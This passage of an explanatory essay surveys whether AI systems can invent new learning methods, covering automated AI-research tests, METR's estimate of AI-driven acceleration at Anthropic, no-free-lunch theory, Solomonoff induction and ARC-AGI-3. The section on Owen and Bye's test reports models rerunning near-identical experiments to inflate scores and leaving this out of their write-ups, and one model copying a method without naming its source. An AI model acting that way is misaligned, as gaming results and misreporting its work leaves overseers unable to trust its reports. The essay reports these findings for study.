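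Researchers could test that claim by running abandoned methods on modern chips, with careful tuning and much more compute. The parallel LSTM is the nearest thing to such a test so far, and it performed almost as well as the Transformer. That one result can't show whether any other abandoned methods are better than current ones, and capsule networks have not had a comparable trial.

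## Can AI systems now invent learning methods?

If new general methods have been rare because too few people looked for them, automated researchers could fix that, since a company could run thousands of copies of one good AI researcher day and night. But if the limit is the computing power to run experiments, most of those copies would be waiting for chips, and they would speed up discovery only by choosing better experiments.

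The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to take over engineering before it took over generating ideas. They doubted its reasoning, novelty and reliability. The 2026 tests mostly fit that expectation. They all had easier goals than replacing backpropagation, such as finding an improvement big enough for one ordinary research paper.

### Rediscovering a recent human method

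*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can match a human invention it has never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a language model after pretraining by having it teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for 125 days) and no internet access.

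The test measures what share of the human method's gain the model's method achieves. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method scoring 51.5 would achieve 15% of the gain.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from rerunning nearly identical experiments. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye estimate 15%, and they think the model copied even that improvement from older methods it knew. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, effectively no improvement.

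The reruns raised the scores because training results vary by chance. If a useless method's score varies with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both models' reasoning reflected the fact that the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating the training "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

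Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, came out before Owen and Bye had finished. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So the models had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once they knew it.

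The test covers only one human method, so other inventions might be easier or harder to match. SDPO is also a much smaller advance than the Transformer. A system that can't yet match SDPO probably can't invent something as general as the Transformer on its own, unless very general ideas are unusually simple.

### Research questions without a score

The goal of Owen and Bye's task was to improve a number, but many research projects start with a question, and the researcher has to decide what would answer it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of automated AI research use narrow tasks with easily verified answers, and that such tasks are weak evidence about open-ended work.

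In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could search the web, but the answers were not online. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a further run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra as a check. Each had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate credits for graphics chips. They read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without human help. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing that hid what the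 agents had done.

The agents were bad at abandoning a failing idea. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent never recommended acceptance in its own reviews, and other reviewing software found many of the problems that human reviewers later raised. But the agent kept going in the same direction and gave too much weight to the most lenient software. Neither agent used half of its model budget (they spent $1,130 and $1,235), and one declared itself finished seven hours early, so a larger budget probably would not have helped much.

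Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may have preferred their own approach to the question, but that is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the agents' own reviews were also unfavorable.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The first version took 45 minutes. By May 2025, 21 successive records had cut that to 3 minutes. METR later counted 82 human steps that together made training 33 times faster.

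The steps vary a lot in originality. An April 2026 note by METR classifies them by depth and by origin. One record came from upgrading a software library, and another came from using an existing method to connect distant layers within a Transformer. Muon, the optimizer that some of the largest models now use in modified form, began as an original idea in the speedrun. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts it among the deep human contributions and reports that it cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

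In METR's study of the contest, the best autonomous AI runs added an improvement of 1 to 1.5%. Recent human steps have been small too. The first 21 records made training 15 times faster, out of a total speedup of 33 times. If both speedups are measured from the same version, the other 61 steps together gave a factor of about 2.2, or 1.3% each, so the best AI runs did about as well as one typical recent human step.

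METR (2026) also estimates that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labor. It proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $1,000 and then gets stuck. It beats people on a budget of $1,500, but people do better with more than $2,500, so its horizon is $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as a tool. A person who knows when to use an agent should do better than either would alone.

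A version of the contest run by the company Prime Intellect counts training steps instead of minutes, so faster chip code doesn't help. The starting version needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. In earlier experiments, the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to other people's entries, so this time the company cut off their internet access. Still, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones.

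Fable 5 did very well in the speedrun but failed almost completely in Owen and Bye's test. The tasks differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that the speedrun rewards carefully combining and tuning known techniques. This can save a lot of compute, and it has produced many of the past gains in efficiency. It's much less clear that more of it would lead to a new general method.

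### A learning rule found by machine search

The best case of a machine inventing a learning method comes from an older approach. Researchers designed temporal-difference learning and Q-learning by hand. Since about 2018, several groups have tried to let a program find such rules. In Oh, Hessel and colleagues' *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), DeepMind researchers made the learning rule itself a neural network. The search has an inner loop and an outer loop:

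1. Game-playing programs start out untrained. As they play, the rule determines how their weights change.
2. The search measures how much reward the programs earn as they learn.
3. It changes the rule's own weights so that the next programs will earn more, and then repeats the process.

A simple version of the rule might contain one adjustable number, which sets how far a prediction moves after each reward. If programs earn an average of 5 points when the number is 0.1 and 7 points when it is 0.2, the search will raise the number. The real rule has many such numbers, and the search uses gradients to adjust them all at once.

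The researchers left the search to find both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions, whereas temporal-difference learning specifies that the predictions should estimate future rewards. The resulting rule had its own substitute for those estimates and its own way of learning from later predictions. Although the search used only toy problems, agents trained with the rule also learned to play much more complex Atari games. They played some of these games reasonably well, but did not match agents trained with the best human-designed rules.

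In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and a larger team at DeepMind reported in *Nature* that they had closed that gap. They searched with complex environments, including 57 Atari games, instead of toy problems. The rule they found outperformed all existing rules on the Atari benchmark. It also beat several leading methods on benchmarks the search had not used.

That is a machine-made learning algorithm that beats the human-designed ones on a standard test and is fairly general within reinforcement learning. But nobody has shown that it works as well outside games and similar simulated tasks, and it doesn't replace backpropagation, which both the search and the game-playing programs depend on. People also decided what form the rule could take, which environments to use and what counted as success. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites work from the same year in which better-chosen training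 environments made the discovered rules more general.

Games suit this kind of search well because a program can play them millions of times and always get a score. Using the same approach to find a better way to pretrain language models would take far more computation, since measuring one candidate properly could mean training a whole model.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research without inventing anything itself, by letting people test their own ideas faster. METR looked for this kind of speedup in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined data on training and compute, unreleased models' scores, and interviews with staff.

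METR's best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

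METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though it considers that figure very uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI.

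Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI made half of all the work 12 times faster and left the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, unchanged, the total time would fall to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54% of what it was. The company would then be about 1.8 times as fast.

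OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports similarly uneven effects. From March to October 2026, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46%. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 35% for launching them. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

METR's estimate may exaggerate the overall improvement because its index consists of tasks with easily checked answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration. But earlier estimates from public models were lower partly because they left out Anthropic's newest internal systems.

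The other weakness is that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the exact causes of the speedup would help competitors and give others a guide to going faster. METR saw no major shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this. As thezvi points out, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that analysis.

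Because of the redactions, the public can't tell whether Anthropic's models have invented any new learning methods. What METR published suggests that the models mostly act as assistants. Staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish also reports that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

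### Could pretraining research follow mathematics?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that deep learning research could change abruptly, and that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027. He compares this to OpenAI's experience with mathematics. In the post that published the company's pretraining losses, he recalls that it had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and that solutions began to arrive one after another when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

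His main reason is that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years. The history of deep learning supports him. Fukushima used rectified units in 1969, four decades before they became standard, and the better starting weights introduced in 2010 follow from a few lines of algebra. An AI system that knew the whole literature and could reason well about networks might find more of these insights.

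The abrupt change in mathematics also makes the failures in Owen and Bye's test less reassuring about 2027. Models just below the necessary level would do poorly on such a test right up to the change. The public tests also did not include the strongest internal models.

OpenAI's own progress is limited evidence for the forecast. Its models' loss fell steeply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He also says that AI has made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models, but doesn't describe them. So AI has begun to contribute to pretraining research at OpenAI, but there is no public evidence yet that it has produced a fundamental advance there.

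The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, as Pachocki partly acknowledges when he writes that deep learning relies more on experimentation. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, and a valid proof settles the question. Testing a new training method requires a training run, which takes far more computation and gives a noisy result that applies only to the scale tested. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 methods and testing each one takes the 3,000 GPU-hours that Owen and Bye allowed. Testing them all would take 30 million GPU-hours, or 125 days on 10,000 chips. If checking a formal proof took one minute, a single computer could check 10,000 of them in a week.

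Pretraining research is still easier to automate than many other kinds because it has a clear measure of success, the model's loss, which a program can compute. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, needed experts to judge their agents' papers. AI systems could therefore test many ideas on small models and discard most of them without using much compute. But results on small models don't always hold for larger ones. Muon's advantage looked larger on small models than it was on large ones, and the Transformer's looked smaller.

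The Chinchilla correction illustrates both sides of Pachocki's argument. The insight was simple, yet leading companies missed it for about two years. But DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to establish it. An AI system might have suspected the mistake sooner and needed fewer runs, but it would still have had to train models of several sizes to find the right balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text.

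## Does theory rule out a learning algorithm that works on every task?

In 2016 Yoshua Bengio wrote in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that no universal learning algorithm exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. He added that people seem to contradict the theorem, because they learn chess, bridge building and AI research, which evolution did not prepare their ancestors for. He suggested that human intelligence relies on general assumptions about the world.

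### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert gave the best-known version of the theorem for learning from labeled examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), which compared learners only on inputs they had not seen in training.

Suppose there are three inputs, A, B and C, and the correct label for each is "yes" or "no". A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labelings. The table shows how two opposite learners do on them:

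| A | B | C | Learner that repeats B's label | Learner that reverses B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | No | Right | Wrong |

Both are right in four of the eight rows, and so is every other learner. A learner's guess for C can depend only on the labels of A and B. Each combination of those two labels appears in two rows, once with "yes" for C and once with "no". The learner makes the same guess in both rows, so it is right in exactly one of them. A learner that guesses at random is also right half the time on average.

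Larger problems work the same way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a function that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would then say that 0 gives 0, but 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three examples, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0.

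Experience with earlier tasks does not help either. Ebtekar and his co-authors repeat the count, treating each whole task as a single example. If every possible series of tasks is equally likely, a learner can infer nothing about the next task from those it has already solved.

### Why the assumption fails

The proof gives all eight labelings equal weight, which assumes that A and B contain no information about C. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) shows how extreme this assumption is with a sequence of one million 1s. Under it, the next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

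If some labelings are more likely than others, the two learners can differ in accuracy. Suppose "all yes" and "all no" each have a probability of 40%, and the other six labelings share the remaining 20% equally. The learner that repeats B's label is right 87% of the time, and the one that reverses it is right 13% of the time.

Real data has regularities of this kind. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program. When they randomly shuffled the data first, it compressed to 837 megabytes. If the reviews had been random text, the chance of compressing them to 393 megabytes would have been less than 1 in 10^1,000,000,000.

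Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that Wolpert never justified giving all situations equal weight, and that doing so assumes from the start that learning is impossible. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already written that he uses equal weights as a mathematical tool and does not claim that they describe the world. His main point is that a learner's success depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. Regularities in the world are not enough, because if C usually differed from B, the second learner in the table would do better.

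Every learner that uses only its data therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that make it prefer some explanations of the data to others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker version of the theorem that needs no averaging. For any such learner, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This rules out an algorithm that works on every conceivable task, but a single bias could still suit most of the tasks people care about.

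Some recent papers draw broader conclusions from the theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses it to argue that a claim of general learning makes sense only for a particular distribution of tasks. This is correct, but that distribution can still be very broad. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) predicts that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will not match a protein specialist unless parts of it specialize internally. That may be true of systems with limited capacity, but the theorem does not imply it, because average performance over all conceivable tasks does not determine performance on these two.

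### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner whose bias is a preference for short computer programs. The data so far is a string x of 0s and 1s. The method considers every program whose output starts with x, and weights each one by two to the minus its length in bits:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output starts with x

The sum leaves out copies of a program that have unused bits at the end, to avoid counting the same program twice. The method then predicts the next bit based on how much weight belongs to programs that print a 0 next and how much belongs to programs that print a 1.

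Suppose the data is 010101 and, for simplicity, only two programs produce it:

1. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over. Its weight is 2^−10, or 1/1,024, and it prints 0 next.
2. A 14-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Its weight is 2^−14, or 1/16,384, and it prints 1 next.
3. The first program has 16 times the weight of the second, so the probability of a 0 is 16/17, or 94%.

If the next bit turns out to be 1, the first program drops out and the second has all the weight.

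If a program of k bits generates the entire sequence, the method makes at most k mistakes. For a 1,000-bit program, that means at most 1,000 mistakes in a billion predictions. The program always fits the data, so M(x) can never fall below 2^−k. Whenever the method's preferred prediction is wrong, it had given the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most k times before it reaches 2^−k.

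A similar bound holds for data with a random element, such as flips of a biased coin. The error is then the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one. According to *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), the expected total of these errors is at most about k × ln 2, where k is the length of the shortest program that defines the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the expected total is at most about 693, however long the sequence is.

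The method is universal because the bound covers every pattern that a computer program can generate. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. Most sequences can't be generated by a program much shorter than the sequence itself, so for them the bound allows a mistake on almost every bit. Wolpert objects that attempts to refute his theorem in this way assume a particular weighting of problems. The preference for short programs is indeed an assumption, but a far weaker one than most learners need.

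The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language raises the bound by only a constant, because a program that translates between two languages has a fixed length. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of language. But Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the programs access to everything the learner already knows, including existing software and data. They prove that another predictor can then do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data.

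### Why no computer can run it

Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell them apart. A computer can estimate M(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate rises as it does so, but the computer cannot calculate how close the estimate is to M(x).

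*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows a further problem with approximations, which is that different versions a computer can run do not always converge on the same predictions as data accumulates. The usual defense against the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary depends on this convergence.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that every predictor a computer can run will fail on some simple sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the predictor is wrong about every bit. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of mistakes on the same sequence.

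A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must therefore be about n bits long or longer. This limit does not explain why general methods are rare, because the sequences that force a predictor to be complex take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg also proves that one short program can eventually learn every sequence that a computer can generate reasonably fast (in fewer than 2^m steps for the first m bits). But after seeing 100 bits, this predictor runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in all, far more than any AI training run could take.

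Leonid Levin found a better way to divide up limited time in 1973. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of k bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−k), and stops when one produces an answer that passes a check. If a k-bit program would solve the problem in t steps, the search takes roughly 2^k × t steps. That is about a million times as long as running the program alone if the program has 20 bits, and about 10^30 times as long if it has 100.

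Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It uses every program that could describe its surroundings and fits what has happened so far, again giving shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI defines an ideal reinforcement learner, but no computer can run it either.

### Do neural networks prefer simple explanations?

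Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks work in so many fields because real data tends to be simple, and the networks are biased toward simplicity in the same sense. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data.

Their main test of language models used GPT-2. They generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from each version of the model and another 100,000 at random. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they used the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. For example, 010101... has a complexity of 2. The averages were:

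| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Random bits | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 before training, all three sizes | About 98.0 |
| Smallest GPT-2 after training | 60.81 |
| Medium GPT-2 after training | 48.41 |
| Large GPT-2 after training | 46.34 |

The difference between untrained networks and random bits is too consistent to be chance, but it is less than half a bit, so nearly all of the preference came from training on text. Repetition is also only one kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer, much as in Solomonoff's weighting.

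In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues used convolutional networks, which are designed for data where neighboring pixels are related. They trained the networks on tables about subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. Neighboring pixels were then no more related than distant ones, yet the networks still predicted well on new rows. This is better evidence of a general bias than the GPT-2 test, because the networks' design did not suit the data.

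Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes hard biases from soft ones. A hard bias rules some solutions out, as when an engineer allows only straight lines. A soft bias allows complicated curves but penalizes them, so the learner uses one only if the data calls for it. Wilson thinks large networks have soft biases, and he uses a bound to explain why such networks can do well on new data:

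error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the trained network, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and a δ of 5%, a network that compresses to 2,000 bits has an error on new data at most 12 percentage points above its training error. If it compressed only to 32 million bits, the bound would be well over 100% and useless. Wilson cites a network with millions of weights for which this kind of calculation guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

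The bound assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A network can memorize random labels, but such a network has no short description, so the bound guarantees nothing about its accuracy on new examples.

Wilson is also a co-author of the Goldblum paper, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that all real datasets share this structure. Ebtekar and colleagues find the evidence on neural networks promising but consider it an open question whether the preference extends to short programs in general. Standard Transformers also do limited computation on each input, so they cannot run many short programs that take a long time to finish. This may contribute to their uneven abilities.

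### How hard is an efficient learner to find?

Theory therefore permits a learner that is useful across a very wide range of real tasks, and current networks are examples. It helps much less in finding a better one. Solomonoff's bound limits how many mistakes a learner needs to make when computing time is unlimited. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data out of their analysis, and they don't know how much of the Transformer's design follows from the task of predicting language and how much is historical accident.

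Even a short learning program can be very hard to find. Goldblum and colleagues mention a vision model, close to the best of its time, that takes only 280 characters of code using a standard software library. More than 10^550 strings of that length are possible. Researchers can find such designs in far fewer attempts because they start from parts that already work, such as convolution. However, none of these theorems gives an estimate of how many attempts the next general method will take.

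## How is the narrowness of AI systems explained?

In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It combined Q-learning with a convolutional network, and on 29 of the games it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score. The researchers used the same learning algorithm, architecture and settings for every game, but they trained a new network for each one on about 38 days' worth of play. A network that had learned Breakout could not play Pong.

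The networks were that narrow because each trained on only one game. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) likewise points out that a network trained on chess generalizes badly to Go, but the algorithm that masters chess can master Go too. The no-free-lunch theorem did not make such narrowness inevitable, since in 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks at once, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm.

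The narrowness of AI systems in 2026 is harder to explain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, but scored poorly on simple puzzle games. Andrej Karpathy had named this pattern "jagged intelligence" in 2024. He wrote that in people, many skills are closely correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood.

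The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 meters away. They advised him to walk. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that in early 2026 a company asked 53 models a similar question about a car wash, and 42 said to walk. A follow-up study of six open models found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. Those models are now old, but the combination of great skill and odd failures has persisted through several generations of models.

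### Games that nobody has seen before

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games meant to be new to whoever plays them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which grew out of François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, released it in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation. The second-best of ten first-time players on each game sets the human standard, and the score for each level is

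score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. An AI that finishes every level but takes 26% more actions than the person scores about 63%, so an AI can get a middling score without failing any games.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize then studied 160 plays by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine their observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but didn't work out that it had to aim the container first. The models also mistook new games for ones from their training data, as when GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout.

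Scores then rose very fast. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The main list of scores, ARC Prize's *Results*, now shows several models close to 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives much lower figures for the standard set-up:

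| Model | Standard set-up | Keeping earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Leading models therefore went from near-total failure to human-level play in less than six months. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar games, because the format became public in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what training data the company used.

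Models with similar scores on one test of new puzzles can also get very different scores on the next. On ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, which uses still pictures instead of games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%. The squared formula exaggerates the difference, and the two models may have had different set-ups. Still, if both models simply had a general ability to handle new puzzles, their scores should have been closer.

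### Work without an answer key

A program can check whether a player has finished an ARC-AGI-3 game, but much paid work has no such check. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that their goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Most benchmarks avoid these difficulties by using self-contained tasks with clear answers.

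METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour.

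METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents also perform worse inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that the companies' own agents can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

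Part of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and someone who already knows the project may need only a tenth of the time. Even divided by ten, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times too long.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes the two AI-written papers that expert reviewers rejected. Together with METR's judgment tasks, this is good evidence of a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. Two papers from one experiment cannot establish a trend, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well. The gap could still be growing if models are improving faster on checkable tasks, but that is hard to establish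 without a common scale. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models, which would help show whether the gap is growing.

### What the training data covers

The explanation closest to the Atari case is that a model is good at whatever its training data covers. A 2026 model has trained on far more tasks than the Atari models did, but it is still weak where its data is thin. Forethought distinguishes the coverage of data from its quantity and quality. For example, a company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but very few recordings of how an analyst builds one. More finished spreadsheets would add quantity without teaching a model how to build one.

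AI companies behave as if this explanation were right. In a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes advertisements for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write up market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, grading rules and explanations of their reasoning. The companies that supply such data earn billions of dollars a year.

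Forethought adds that in AI research, an AI system might be worse at using a technique it has just invented than at using older methods. Current models are good at using the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it, and a technique invented last week would have no such literature.

One objection to the data explanation is that models now solve problems whose solutions were in nobody's data. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. A defender of the data explanation can answer that the training data covers the individual steps of mathematical reasoning extremely well, even if this combination of them was new. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, and coverage explains nothing if we infer it after the fact from every success. A test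 would need a measure of how far a task is from the training data, and a prediction that scores fall with distance. The Witness results suggest such a decline, but they cover only a few games and do not measure the distance.

Patel offers another argument for the importance of data. He writes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and that outsiders can copy data from a public model's answers but not its architecture or training tricks. If architecture and tricks drove progress, he reasons, catching up should be harder. But even if a secret new architecture made a model's answers better, rivals could still imitate them by training on those answers. Fast catch-up is therefore only weak evidence about where the leaders' advantage came from.

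### How much data does a person need?

Thin coverage would matter less if models could learn a new skill from a few examples, as people often do. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel puts the difference between people and leading models at close to a million-fold. His calculation has three parts:

1. A person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour.
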